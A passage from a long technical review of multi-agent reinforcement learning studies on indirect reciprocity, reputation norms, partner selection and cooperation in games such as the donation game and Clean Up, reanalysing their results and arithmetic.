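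The reward formula has no term for reputation, but agents can still earn a higher reward by having a good one. Suppose a discriminator has w = 0.6 and plays the imagined game by its current rule. When it is good, it and its copy help each other, which adds 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 to its reward. When it is bad, they refuse each other, which adds nothing. Good standing therefore adds 2.4 a round, while helping a real partner lowers its reward by only 0.4, so the agent should help good partners even if every other agent defects.

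Comparing against introspection runs under norm 0 would show how much of the effect depends on informative labels. The paper plots such runs but doesn't discuss them. The written description of the plot gives the same numbers as the description of the fixed-discriminator plot, including a rise to almost 90% that contradicts the 75% in the text.

### Two readings of the same label

Introspection created a new problem. At w = 0.6, 45% of the agents learned to be discriminators, while 37.5% became antidiscriminators and 12.5% always defected.

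Stern judging works equally well with either reading of the labels, as explained earlier, so nothing in the game favours one over the other.

Some groups contain both discriminators, which help good agents, and antidiscriminators, which help bad ones. Apart from errors, stern judging then always labels discriminators good and antidiscriminators bad, so each agent helps only its own type. In a group of ten split evenly, four of an agent's nine possible partners are of its own type, so the cooperation rate is about 44%.

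An even split also hurts cooperation within each camp. Since p − m is close to zero, a selfish agent gains almost nothing from either label and does best to defect against everyone. Anastassacos and colleagues also observe that disagreement about the labels sometimes allows unconditional defection to emerge.

They report the percentage of each rule across all runs combined, so the figures don't show how often individual groups were divided. If every group had contained the same mix of 45%, 37.5% and 12.5%, cooperation would have been about 40%. Cooperation reached 75%, so most groups must have largely agreed on a label, with some groups choosing 1 and others 0.

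The imitation model of Santos and colleagues mostly avoids this problem. Under stern judging, its population consists entirely of discriminators about half the time and entirely of antidiscriminators the other half, and it cooperates in both states. Copying spreads an agent's whole rule, including how it interprets the labels, whereas each Q-learner has to learn an interpretation for itself.

Anastassacos and colleagues conclude that introspection doesn't solve the labelling problem. With a heavy weight on the copy, it may make the problem worse. Suppose there is one antidiscriminator among nine discriminators. It is bad, so nobody helps it. Without introspection, it could help a good partner once, losing 1, and then gain 4.95 after discounting when the next discriminator helps it, for a net gain of 3.95. With w = 0.6, it would lose 0.4 by helping and gain 1.98. But once it is good, it refuses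 to help its good copy, so it also loses 2.38 from the imagined game. Helping would therefore leave it about 0.8 worse off, so it has no reason to change.

Fixed discriminators can prevent the disagreement by giving one label a head start. Anastassacos and colleagues report that seeding 5% of the population with them and setting w = 0.6 were enough for at least 90% cooperation. They don't give the population size for this result, but it can't have been ten, because 5% of ten is half an agent.

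### When agents also hand out the labels

In the experiments so far, a central observer applied a norm known to work. Anastassacos and colleagues then removed the observer. After each encounter, a randomly chosen third agent judged both players but earned nothing directly for doing so. Agents had to learn what labels to give as well as how to react to them.

Their forerunner was the evolutionary model in *Cooperation with Bottom-up Reputation Dynamics* (Xu, García and Handfield, 2019), where each agent had one of four rules for acting and one of 16 norms for judging its partners. Cooperation fell to between 3% and 7% of what the best imposed norm achieved. The norms that support cooperation can keep out defectors but not agents that act like everyone else and judge differently, because those agents earn almost the same payoff. Such agents can take over by chance, and defectors can then invade.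 When Xu and colleagues allowed only stern judging and simple standing, which differ in one case out of four, cooperation recovered to 85% of the level under the best imposed norm.

The Q-learners also defected on their own. With half the population fixed as discriminators, cooperation between the learners reached only 30%. Introspection alone produced more cooperation, but the agents still failed to coordinate. Combining the two, with half the agents fixed and w = 0.6, gave 80% cooperation. About 80% of agents then acted as discriminators, and 75% judged by image scoring.

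Anastassacos and colleagues describe discriminators under image scoring as a stable equilibrium. This is doubtful because image scoring also gives credit for helping bad partners. With five fixed discriminators among an agent's nine possible partners, a good label is worth at least 0.99 × 5/9 × 5 = 2.75 in the next round. Even if only three-quarters of judges use image scoring and the others call everyone bad, helping lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now and raises it by about 2.1 in the next round. A selfish learner should therefore help bad partners too.

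The paper doesn't specify whether the rule percentages include the fixed agents. If they do, half the population counts as discriminators from the start, which makes the figure for discriminators less surprising. The paper also doesn't specify how the fixed agents judge. They presumably serve as judges about half the time, so if they follow a set norm, the experimenters are still imposing about half of the judgments. I would put little weight on the 80% as evidence that learners can build a reputation system themselves.

 

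### What the learners could see

The main negative result depends on whether the learners saw their own labels, which the paper leaves unclear. The success of the fixed discriminators suggests that the learners did see them, as explained earlier.

The rules the agents learned don't show whether an agent could see its own label. Discriminating, antidiscriminating and always defecting all ignore that label, as they would have to if the agent couldn't see it. But a fully informed selfish agent would learn the same rules, because its current label changes neither the payoff it gives up by helping nor the later return.

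If the first experiment did leave out the agents' own labels, equilibrium selection isn't needed to explain the defection at b/c = 5. The 40% cooperation at b/c = 10 would then need a different explanation, such as the outdated estimates that Geng and colleagues found in pairs of learners without reputations. In their analysis, such cooperation can survive exploration rates up to 0.68 at this ratio. A comparison with norm 0 at b/c = 10 would help separate the two explanations, but the text discusses that comparison only at b/c = 5. It also doesn't give the agents' starting estimates.

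Even if the agents saw both labels, the experiment tested only one learning algorithm, with one learning rate and one exploration rate. It shows that public reputations and a good norm are not always enough for Q-learners to start cooperating, but not that Q-learners need fixed partners or a different reward. Chiva Gil later got Q-learners to cooperate under stern judging without either.

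## Later studies in which observed reputation is enough

Chiva Gil trained 500 Q-learners instead of ten. Random pairs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and a central observer then updates both players' reputation labels by a fixed norm. Each agent sees its own label as well as its partner's, so a one-step learner can connect losing a good reputation with the defection that caused it. The rewards are the game payoffs, and every agent learns.

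The population learned to discriminate and ended up cooperating under stern judging and simple standing. It collapsed into defection under image scoring, shunning and a control norm that labels everyone bad.

### Why two of the norms fail

Under all four norms, an agent has the same reason to help a good partner. The norms differ only in the reputation an agent gets for how it treats a bad partner.

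Image scoring lets discriminators drift towards helping everybody, as explained earlier. Under shunning, bad labels spread because anyone who meets a bad partner becomes bad. Suppose everyone is a discriminator but makes a mistake 5% of the time. Only agents that help a good partner end a round good, so the share of good agents falls to 95% of its previous value each round and tends to zero. Bad agents can become good again only by helping a good partner, and good partners soon become scarce.

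Chiva Gil also found that stern judging needs fewer discriminators than simple standing to set off cooperation. The reason may again be how the two norms judge helping a bad partner. With b = 5, c = 1, γ = 0.99, and a population of 30% discriminators and 70% defectors, refusing a bad partner beats helping by 1 under simple standing, which is the cost saved, and by 2.49 under stern judging, because helping would also spoil the helper's label. Stern judging therefore more strongly discourages helping everyone, which does nothing to make a good label valuable.

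### Reaching the tipping point

In Chiva Gil's runs, discriminating and defecting compete at first. Once enough agents discriminate, the population shifts rapidly to cooperation. That number of discriminating agents is the stag-hunt threshold described earlier, and the learners have to reach it before defection takes over.

They are unlikely to have crossed it by luck. If each untrained agent is equally likely to help or refuse good partners, and likewise bad ones, then on average a quarter of agents are discriminators and a quarter are antidiscriminators. At b/c = 5, discriminators need a lead of 20.2 percentage points. In a group of ten, they have that lead among an agent's nine possible partners about 24% of the time. Among 499 possible partners, they need a lead of 101 agents, which is more than six standard deviations from the average. Even at b/c = 8, the highest ratio Chiva Gil tested,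 the required lead is about four standard deviations from the average. The learning process must therefore be producing discriminators.

Chiva Gil compared four learning algorithms under stern judging, at ratios from 2 to 8. Online Q-learning updates the table after every encounter. Online SARSA does the same, but it values the next state by the action the agent takes there instead of the best one, so the agent's random exploration lowers its estimates. The other two variants collect a batch of experiences before updating. Going by their names and Chiva Gil's brief description, one moves each table entry once, by the average of its errors, while the other updates the entries one experience at a time. If α = 0.1 and a batch includes ten visits to an entry, averaging closes 10% of the gap between the old estimate and a constant target, while sequential updating closes 65%.

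Randomness in the updates helped populations reach the tipping point, as did an effective learning rate that depends on how often the agent visits an entry, as in the sequential variant. Averaging weakens both. Visit-dependent updates might help because a learner that mostly defects revises its estimate of defection quickly but keeps an older, more favourable estimate of helping. Geng and colleagues showed that outdated estimates can sustain some cooperation even without reputations. But Chiva Gil's Q-learners defected under the control norm, so outdated estimates alone can't explain the learners' success under stern judging.

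### Learning without seeing one's own label

Smit and Santos (2024) had more mixed results in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*. They divided 50 otherwise identical Q-learners into a majority of 45 and a minority of five. In each encounter, one agent chooses whether to donate to the other, and the observer relabels only the donor. The donor sees the recipient's label and whether the two belong to the same group, but not its own label.

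An ordinary one-step learner in this position would find defection better by exactly c. Smit and Santos avoid this problem by having each agent credit the result of receiving a donation, or failing to receive one, to its own latest decision as a donor, because that decision produced the label its partner has just reacted to. Agents are recipients as often as they are donors, so on average one such result arrives per decision. Helping a good partner is therefore better than defecting if pb > c, where p is again the share of discriminators and no discount factor is needed.

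Smit and Santos ran each norm 50 times for 250,000 interactions at b/c = 10, with learning and exploration rates of 0.1. They measured fairness as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group. The theoretical column gives the most cooperative stable outcome in their evolutionary model.

| Norm within groups | Norm between groups | Cooperation in theory | Cooperation among learners | Fairness among learners |
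|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Stern judging | 0.971 | 0.652 | 0.909 |
| Simple standing | Simple standing | 0.971 | 0.090 | 0.741 |
| Image scoring | Image scoring | 0 | 0.100 | 0.712 |
| Shunning | Shunning | 0.332 | 0.118 | 0.917 |
| Stern judging | Shunning | 0.965 | 0.718 | 0.727 |

Only stern judging produces much cooperation when one norm covers every encounter. Simple standing does no better than image scoring, for which the theory predicts no cooperation, so the few donations under either norm probably come from exploration. The fairness scores in these rows mean little because they compare two very small payoffs. Shunning, for example, has the highest fairness score in the table even though agents almost never help each other.

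The last row has the most cooperation but is less fair than using stern judging in all encounters. About 82% of encounters are between members of the same group, so the norm within groups largely determines total cooperation. But a minority agent meets members of its own group in only four of its 49 encounters, and shunning applies in nearly all the others.

Smit and Santos also found that a defecting majority makes the minority defect, but the majority can still cooperate when the minority defects. In their theoretical model, the minority is 10% of the population and b/c = 5. If the majority always defects, a good label can bring a minority agent at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 per encounter, less than the cost of 1. If the minority always defects, a good label can still bring a majority agent 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

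At lower benefit-to-cost ratios, the learners reached cooperation less often, and success depended on how many of them started with a discriminator's estimates. The earlier experiments similarly needed discriminators, but those were fixed, whereas these agents keep learning. Chiva Gil cites Smit and Santos, along with Anastassacos and colleagues, for the pessimistic results that the newer experiments improve on.

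The two studies disagree about simple standing, which succeeds with Chiva Gil's learners and fails with Smit and Santos's even at b/c = 10. The agents' own labels, the groups, the one-sided game and the credit rule all differ between the studies, and any of these might be responsible. The success of stern judging looks more robust. (In both studies the designer fixes the norm. Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026), in *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, have a central learner choose it for a population that copies successful strategies.)

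### Starting from universal defection

Geng and colleagues started every agent with a table that ranked defection above cooperation in every situation. Each agent observed its own reputation label and, with probability q, its partner's. When it could not see its partner's label, it treated the partner as good.

The main reputation experiment had 100 agents, with b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.9 and γ = 0.999. Exploration fell from 1 to 0.01 during training, and the agents updated their tables from averaged batches of 64 interactions. Over 100 runs, the agents moved from universal defection to discrimination. However, the experiment used the restricted version of image scoring, in which agents always defect against bad partners.

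The simulations of the leading eight are better evidence. The learners again started from universal defection, and they could reach each of the eight cooperative strategies under its own norm, including those for stern judging and simple standing. Optimistic starting estimates can't explain this, and the simulations didn't add fixed discriminators or change the reward.

Cooperation in the reputation game requires only moderate concern for the future, although the paper's title credits cooperation to that concern. At these settings, the condition γq > c/b holds for any discount factor above 0.222. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the advantage of helping a good partner, γqb − c, only from 3.46 to 3.50, while the long-run value of mutual cooperation grows from 400 to 4,000. The learner therefore has to detect almost the same difference between much larger numbers. The image-scoring experiment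 used only γ = 0.999, so it doesn't test where cooperation breaks down.

Universal defection is stable, and Geng and colleagues attribute the learners' escape from it to sampling noise. A small batch may contain unusually good results from helping, and if enough estimates shift together, cooperation becomes advantageous. The noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size. In a separate stag hunt without reputations, agents that began by defecting switched to cooperation sooner when their batches were smaller.

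Noise doesn't easily explain why these learners escaped when the ten learners of Anastassacos and colleagues did not. Geng and colleagues derive a formula for the stag hunt in which the chance of escape falls exponentially with the batch size divided by the learning rate. That ratio is 64/0.1 = 640 in their own reputation experiment. For the earlier learners, it was 1/0.01 = 100 if they updated after each encounter, so they had more noise and should have escaped more easily. This comparison is rough because the formula describes a much simpler game.

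### Calculating the return instead of sampling it

Lin and colleagues' agent calculates how a small change in its behaviour would affect it through other agents' responses, instead of discovering by trial and error that a good reputation is beneficial.

In their donation game, a donor can give any amount from 0 to 1, which costs it c per unit and brings the recipient b per unit. The recipient then rates the donor from 0 to 1, and the rating joins the donor's public record. Suppose the donor gives slightly more:

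1. The donor immediately loses c for each extra unit.
2. The recipient's rating rises or falls, depending on the norm.
3. The new rating changes the donor's record.
4. A later partner reads the record and gives the donor more or less than before.
5. The donor gains or loses b for each unit of that change.

Each of steps 2 to 4 has a slope, the amount by which its output changes for a small change in its input. Multiplying the slopes gives the effect on the donor's total reward per extra unit given:

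−c + b × (rating slope) × (record slope) × (partner's slope)

If several later partners read the record, the second term becomes a sum over them. This total is the reciprocity gradient, and the agent adjusts its behaviour in the direction that raises its reward.

For example, suppose b = 5 and c = 1, with one later partner and slopes of 1. For a good recipient, the gradient is −1 + 5 = 4, so the agent should give more. Under stern judging, giving to a bad recipient lowers the agent's rating, so that slope becomes −1. The gradient is then −1 − 5 = −6, and the agent should give less. The agent can work out both directions without trying each action and waiting for the consequences.

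A partner that gives more may also improve its own record, which changes how others treat and rate it. The software adds up all these effects with backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients in neural networks. The agent doesn't need to know the other agents' rules, because it trains networks to predict their gifts and ratings from past encounters. It then freezes those networks and improves its own behaviour against them in simulation.

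Lin and colleagues tested an agent that learned both how much to give and how to rate others. One of its opponents always defected, and the other gave more as its own and its partner's reputation rose. The agent earned 99% of the reference reward for full cooperation. Standard learning methods in the same test produced policies that ignored reputation.

In that test, however, the same agents met repeatedly, so direct reciprocity could contribute. When a single round of pairings ruled out direct reciprocity, the agent's payoff fell to 79% of the reference. This is the more relevant result for indirect reciprocity alone. The agent's gifts still depended on reputation, but its ratings became constant. In a separate test of only giving, with stern-judging opponents, performance stayed between 93% and 95% as the population grew from five to 30.

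Even when selfish learners can observe reputations, they do not always learn to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma against two stern-judging opponents, the agent learned to respond to reputations but also defected against partners in good standing to get the temptation payoff.

All the opponents follow fixed rules, so the experiments leave out the coordination problem that populations of Q-learners struggled with. If everyone else defects regardless of an agent's reputation, the partner's slope is zero and the gradient is −c, so even an agent that calculates the gradient perfectly will learn to keep defecting. Ordinary Q-learners also learned to discriminate once Anastassacos and colleagues supplied enough fixed discriminators, at least with two labels and two actions. The reciprocity gradient makes the return on a good reputation easier to find, but only when other agents already provide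 that return.

### Which differences could explain the reversal

The studies in which a whole population learns differ in many ways at once:

| Study | Learners | What each observes | Updates | Exploration | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues | 10 | Partner's label and probably its own | Learning rate 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Smit and Santos | 50 | Partner's label and group relation | After each interaction, learning rate 0.1, benefits credited to the last donor decision | 0.1 | None |
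| Chiva Gil | 500 | Both labels | Four variants | Rate not given | Not given |
| Geng and colleagues, image scoring | 100 | Own label, and partner's with probability 0.9 | Averaged batches of 64, learning rate 0.1 | 1 falling to 0.01 | 0.999 |

The discount factor is an unlikely explanation, because raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 at b/c = 5 with visible labels lowers the required share of discriminators only from 20.2% to 20.0%. Population size is also an unlikely explanation, at least if early luck matters, because a large group is less likely to start with a big enough lead.

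Constant exploration makes cooperation slightly harder. A discriminator that explores 10% of the time helps good partners in 95% of encounters and bad ones in 5%, so a good label is worth 10% less and the required share rises to 22.4%. Exploration that starts high and then falls may affect learning in other ways, but none of these studies isolates those effects.

Whether agents see their own label could explain the whole difference between the studies, since the earlier Q-learners may not have seen theirs. If they did, the update rule is the most likely explanation, because Chiva Gil changed the algorithm while keeping stern judging and found that the change affected how often populations cooperated.

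Experimenters have also varied the norm and the benefit-to-cost ratio separately. Smit and Santos varied the number of agents that start as discriminators, while Geng and colleagues varied batch size only in the game without reputations. Chiva Gil also calls the state representation crucial, but the published charts compare only norms, algorithms and benefit-to-cost ratios. The most useful missing comparison is between the same Q-learners with and without their own labels under stern judging.

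## Choosing partners by reputation

The experiments described so far paired agents at random. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) instead let agents choose their partners after seeing everyone's last action. These agents learned to cooperate, while agents with random partners learned to defect. This result is the standard evidence for reputation-based matching among learners, but the design changes more than who meets whom.

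### From exploitation to cooperation

Each agent has two neural networks. At the start of a round, the selection network takes every other agent's last action as input and picks a partner. The playing network then takes the partner's last action as input and chooses whether to cooperate. An agent can't refuse to play with one that picks it, and any number of agents may pick the same partner. Both networks learn only from the game payoffs: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player cooperates, 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. This is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus 1 on every payoff.

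A playing network that remembers only its partner's last action can learn only four rules: always cooperate, always defect, copy that action or do the opposite. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi call copying "tit-for-tat", the usual name for repaying a partner in kind, although here the partner may have played that action against somebody else. The last action therefore works like an image score with two values, and a tit-for-tat agent is a discriminator.

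Over 14 runs, the populations went through four phases:

1. Until about episode 2,500, agents learned to defect. They had not yet learned whom to pick, so cooperating did not attract partners.
2. The selection networks then learned to find cooperators, and the playing networks defected against them. Exploitation replaced mutual defection as agents got better at choosing.
3. From about episode 5,000, more agents played tit-for-tat, and exploiters increasingly met retaliation. By episode 10,000, mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and 90% of the agents picked had cooperated in their previous game.
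4. After about episode 15,000, most games ended in mutual cooperation, and tit-for-tat was the most common rule.

Agents that explored more moved through these phases faster but cooperated less at the end. When agents explored too little, they failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

### The cost of punishing a defector

Tit-for-tat spread most widely, but unconditional cooperators generally earned the most during the third phase. Earlier, at episode 2,500, other agents picked them far more often than anyone else, but mostly to exploit them, and they earned only about as much as the rest.

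Tit-for-tat agents face the same problem that Ana faced under image scoring. Partner choice would help her if she could decline to play with Ben, but in this model Ben can pick her and she has to play. If she defects, she earns 1 instead of 0, but the agents choosing partners in the next round see only that she defected. If she misses one game with a cooperator as a result, she loses 3. A selfish agent should therefore cooperate even with Ben. But if everyone did that, defectors would thrive, so unconditional cooperators depend on other agents to punish defectors and bear the losses that follow.

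Ren and Zeng have studied agents that can refuse to play. Their *Reputation-based interaction promotes cooperation with reinforcement learning* (2023), which Li and colleagues cite, ties reputation to interaction. Their later *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses no reputation score. It places agents on a grid with four neighbours each. Two neighbours play only if both agree, and each agent must treat all its partners alike in a given round. Agents learned to prefer cooperative neighbours, and cooperators formed clusters. Longer memories made learning more efficient.

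That model uses the weak prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which an agent earns 0 whether it plays against a defector or doesn't play at all. A cooperator therefore neither gains nor loses in that round by turning a defector away, which is unusual. The agents also learn from a comparison with the average payoff of agents that chose the other action, so the design changes the reward as well as the matching.

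### What the random-matching control leaves open

The control in the 2019 study does not show what observed reputation could have done without partner choice, because the playing network receives its partner's last action but not its own. As calculated earlier, defection is worth exactly c more than cooperation to a one-step learner in this position, even if all its partners are discriminators. Chiva Gil's Q-learners saw both labels and learned to cooperate with random partners, although under stern judging.

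The main experiment does not isolate the effect of matching either. Both networks see the partner's last action, so defectors face retaliation as well as fewer games. Showing the last action to the selection network but not to the playing network would separate the two effects, because the playing network could then learn only to cooperate with everyone or with no one.

The more often an agent is picked, the more games it plays, which gives it more chances to earn and its network more training data per episode. No payoff is negative, so being picked never lowers an agent's total payoff. A cooperator picked by ten defectors earns 0 from those games, whereas it would lose 10 with the plain donation-game payoffs. The earlier payoff-shift example showed that this difference can determine whether cooperating earns more than defecting.

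Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, tested partner selection with negative payoffs. Their 32 agents earned 0.2 each for mutual cooperation and −0.2 each for mutual defection. When only one agent defected, it earned 0.3 and the cooperator earned −0.3. In the simplified model used earlier, where good standing brings a second game, a one-time defector gains 0.1 in each of two games. It then misses a game worth 0.198 after discounting, slightly less than the 0.2 it gained, so extra games alone would not quite sustain cooperation. The agents still learned to cooperate, so something else must have helped, such as retaliation or repeated meetings with the same partner.

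Son and colleagues give evidence that repeated meetings support cooperation. In a separate experiment, they placed agents on networks and picked each agent's opponents at random from its neighbours. Most of the densely connected populations ended in complete mutual defection, but this outcome was less common in sparse networks with long paths between agents. Having few opponents can therefore support cooperation even when agents don't choose their partners. They attribute the success of partner selection to the narrower range of opponents it produces. If they are right, some of the cooperation in these models is direct reciprocity.

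Son and colleagues also point out that the selection network in the 2019 study received implicit information about identity. It presumably got each agent's last action in a fixed position, so it could learn to favour a particular agent instead of whoever had just cooperated. They score every candidate with the same network, which removes this information unless they add an identity code. Their agents cooperated without the code, so selection can work from the record alone.

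With one remembered action, adding the code reduced mutual cooperation to below 30%. With five or ten, mutual cooperation was above 50% and no longer significantly different from the level without identities. Son and colleagues explain that defectors who know identities can single out unconditional cooperators and avoid agents that retaliate. Without identities, a defector that sees only one cooperative action can't tell an unconditional cooperator from a tit-for-tat player.

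An agent can also easily fake a record of one action. If it plays two games in a round and partners for the next round see only its last action, it can defect in the first game and cooperate in the second. When its partners cooperate regardless, it earns 4 + 3 = 7, compared with 6 for cooperating in both, and it still looks like a cooperator. Retaliation can stop this if the record updates between games, because the second partner then defects and the total falls to 4.

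The playing network in the 2019 study couldn't deliberately learn to fake a good reputation, because its inputs included neither its own last action nor the number of games left. In Son and colleagues' runs without identities, longer records made no significant difference, so faking was probably not a serious problem there. It could become one for agents that can observe and plan their own reputations.

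### One witness per game

In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (2026), Leung, Turrini and colleagues removed the assumption that everyone sees everyone's last action. They kept the payoffs of the 2019 study and used 30 agents in the main comparison. In the most restricted version, an agent remembers only the last thing each other agent did to it. The researchers then added information in different ways:

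| What agents know | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|
| Their own experience only | Below 20% |
| Their own experience, with both partners learning from each game whom to pick | Above 40% |
| Everyone's last action, with probability 0.3 at each decision, and otherwise their own experience | About 85% |
| Their own experience and the games they witness, with one random witness per game and both partners learning whom to pick | Above 90% |

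In the 2019 study, only the agent that chose its partner updated its selection network. The witness version lets both partners learn, so the fair comparison is between the second and fourth rows. One witness per game raises mutual cooperation from a little over 40% to more than 90%.

When agents had only their own experience, exploitation was the most common outcome. Defectors could find cooperators to exploit, and a cooperator had no warning about a defector it had not met. Agents also kept returning to the same partners, picking an average of 1.5 different ones per episode, compared with 4.26 with witnesses.

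Having a single witness doubles the number of actions an agent observes. In a typical round, an agent plays one game with a partner it picks and another with an agent that picks it, and witnesses a third between two others. It observes two actions by others in its own games and two more in the game it witnesses. In populations of 50, mutual cooperation fell to about 85%, but adding a second witness brought it back above 90%.

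Cooperation also depended on keeping enough agents willing to retaliate. With a higher learning rate or more exploration, more agents became unconditional cooperators, and mutual cooperation stayed below 80%. The experiment shows that third-party information helps agents that can choose partners. But as in the 2019 study, agents used the same information to choose partners and to decide how to play, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from better partner choices and how much from better-directed retaliation.

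### Leaving without knowing anyone's record

*Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) removes all third-party information. Twenty agents start in random pairs. After each game, either partner can leave, and agents without partners get new ones at random. An agent sees what its current partner did in their previous game but knows nothing about a new partner. Mutual cooperation gives each agent a payoff of 3, and mutual defection gives each a payoff of 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

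Everyone plays one game per round, so good conduct can't bring extra games, and adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change incentives. The agents also learn from their total reward over the rest of the episode instead of looking one step ahead, so they can detect losses that arrive several rounds after a defection.

After five million episodes, mutual cooperation reached about 75%. Most agents defected in their first game with a stranger and then usually stayed with that partner. From the second game onwards, they mostly cooperated unconditionally or played tit-for-tat, and many left partners that defected. When partners were matched at random, the agents quickly learned to defect.

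Defecting against strangers helps protect established partnerships. Suppose every pair defects in its first game and cooperates from then on, and agents leave any partner who defects after the first game. An agent in an established pair earns 3 a round. A serial cheat earns 1 in its first game with each partner and 5 in its second, after which the partner leaves. The cheat also averages 3, so the low payoff in the first game just cancels the gain from cheating. If strangers cooperated in their first game, the cheat could earn 5 every round.

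Tit-for-tat partners make cheating less attractive because they answer a defection in the first game by defecting in the second. But two tit-for-tat players who both defect at first will keep defecting unless one of them explores, so some players need to forgive. This may explain why unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players both survived. About a quarter of agents changed partners each round, and new pairs usually begin by defecting, which could explain much of the missing cooperation.

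Russell and colleagues also let agents learn separate rules for the first, second and later games. These agents defected in the first two games and mostly cooperated afterwards. A serial cheat would now earn 1, 1 and 5, an average of 2.33, so cheating earns less than staying. But mutual cooperation reached only about 60% after ten million episodes. Russell and colleagues think the larger set of strategies made it harder for agents to learn which partnerships would be rewarding in the long run.

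The experiment shows that a population can learn to cooperate without reputation. Agents could also reciprocate directly within a pair, however, so the cooperation may not be due to matching alone. Random matching removes both lasting partnerships and the choice to leave. A control with permanent pairs would show how much cooperation reciprocity could produce without that choice.

*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026), by the same three researchers, uses a mathematical model to isolate the effect of matching. Each agent has a single probability of cooperating, which it uses with every partner, so it can't retaliate. It adjusts this probability in whichever direction raises its reward. A fixed rule keeps a pair together if both cooperate and otherwise assigns the agent a new partner at random.

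Suppose half the population always cooperates and half always defects, and an agent plays two rounds. If it defects in the first round, it gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability 1/2. If it cooperates, there is a 1/2 chance that its partner also cooperated, in which case they stay together and the partner cooperates again. Otherwise, it gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability 1/2. Cooperating therefore raises its chance of having a cooperative partner in the second round from 1/2 to 3/4, which is worth b/4.

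In general, the gain is b times the variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population. Raising its own probability costs the agent c in both rounds, so two-round learning favours cooperation only if

b × variance > 2c

The variance can't exceed 1/4, so b must be more than 8c. (The paper states b > 4c, but its formula gives b > 8c.) Two rounds are therefore never enough at b = 5 and c = 1. Longer episodes relax the requirement because a good partnership can last longer.

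The opposite rule, which keeps only mutual defectors together, gives the same incentive in the two-round case. A defector then risks playing another defector twice, while a cooperator always gets a new partner. If pairs always stay together or always separate, an agent's actions can't affect whom it plays next, and the population converges to defection.

Matching can therefore favour cooperation without reputation or retaliation, but only while agents differ enough. As all agents become more cooperative, a new partner becomes almost as good as the old one, so the incentive to cooperate weakens. Russell and colleagues prove that the average dynamics stop short of full cooperation for this reason.

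### Partner choice or indirect reciprocity?

Biologists distinguish indirect reciprocity from another way that a reputation for helping can benefit the helper. Suppose a villager helps a neighbour mend a roof. Under indirect reciprocity, somebody who hears about it spends a day helping the villager for nothing. Somebody else might instead pick the villager as a business partner because he seems reliable, and both would profit. In *The benefits of being seen to help others*, Roberts, Raihani and colleagues (2021) call this second case reputation-based partner choice and criticise the use of "indirect reciprocity" for both cases.

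The 2019 model combines partner choice with indirect reciprocity. An agent picks a cooperator because it expects to gain from the game, which is partner choice. If it then cooperates because of its partner's record with others, it gives up 1 to provide a benefit of 3, which is indirect reciprocity. But if the two agents have met before, it may be returning a favour from its partner.

Roberts and colleagues accept that indirect reciprocity can include donors choosing whom to help, which can make even image scoring more stable. But they argue that choosing a partner for repeated interaction turns the process into direct reciprocity. They distinguish indirect reciprocity from "observer tit-for-tat", a strategy that uses a stranger's record at the first meeting and then reciprocates directly. This strategy may better describe the agents with witnesses, which concentrated on about four chosen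 partners per episode. The agents in *Defection at First Sight* have no reputations in this sense, because none of them learns about games between others.

The 2019 experiment does not establish indirect reciprocity, because it did not rule out direct reciprocity. A stricter test would let agents choose partners by their records but stop any two agents from meeting twice, which would make direct reciprocity impossible. Hiding the records during play would then show how much of the remaining cooperation came from partner choice.

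For partner choice, Roberts and colleagues assume that potential partners differ in quality or intentions, since otherwise there would be nothing to choose between. The variance condition of Russell and colleagues makes this assumption precise for the simplest learners. Indirect reciprocity does not need such differences, because agents have a reason to cooperate even when everyone is a discriminator.

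## A built-in desire for reputation, compared with human groups

In the partner-choice experiments, a good reputation benefited an agent only through its effect on how other agents behaved. Researchers at Google DeepMind instead built agents with a built-in motivation to have a good reputation, and compared them with people playing a similar game. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) first described the work in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) interpret the same results more cautiously in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*.

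### Apples and a dirty river

In the game, called Clean Up, five players move around a small two-dimensional map and score points by eating apples in an orchard. Pollution builds up in a river some distance away, which slows the growth of apples and, above a certain level, stops it. Players can clean the river, but they have to leave the orchard to do it. They can also fine each other. In the human version, the player who issues a fine loses 4 points and the player who receives it loses 40.

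In Clean Up, cleaning benefits all five players, including those who never clean, so no player can help only those with good reputations. A player can respond to a free rider only by fining it or by cleaning less, which hurts everyone. Discriminators therefore can't exist in this game, and even if reputation makes players clean, the result isn't indirect reciprocity in the strict sense.

The incentives also differ from those of the donation game. Hughes and colleagues counted people as cooperators if they cleaned for at least 76 time steps in an episode, and compared how many apples cooperators and free riders ate on average:

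| | Player cleans | Player free-rides |
|---|---|---|
| Other four clean | 372 | 466 |
| Other four free-ride | 150 | 110 |

A player does better by free riding if the others clean. But a lone cleaner eats more on average than a player in a group where nobody cleans, so even selfish players have some reason to clean. These averages come from groups that formed naturally, so other differences between the groups may contribute. The game is closer to chicken than to a prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, each driver wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash.

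### People with and without names

The human experiment had 120 participants in 24 groups of five. Each group played seven episodes with identifiable players and seven with anonymous players, and half the groups started with each condition. Participants earned half a penny per point on top of a £15 base payment.

In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and five bars on the screen showed how much each had cleaned recently. In the anonymous condition, the other four players looked the same, and participants saw only their own bar.

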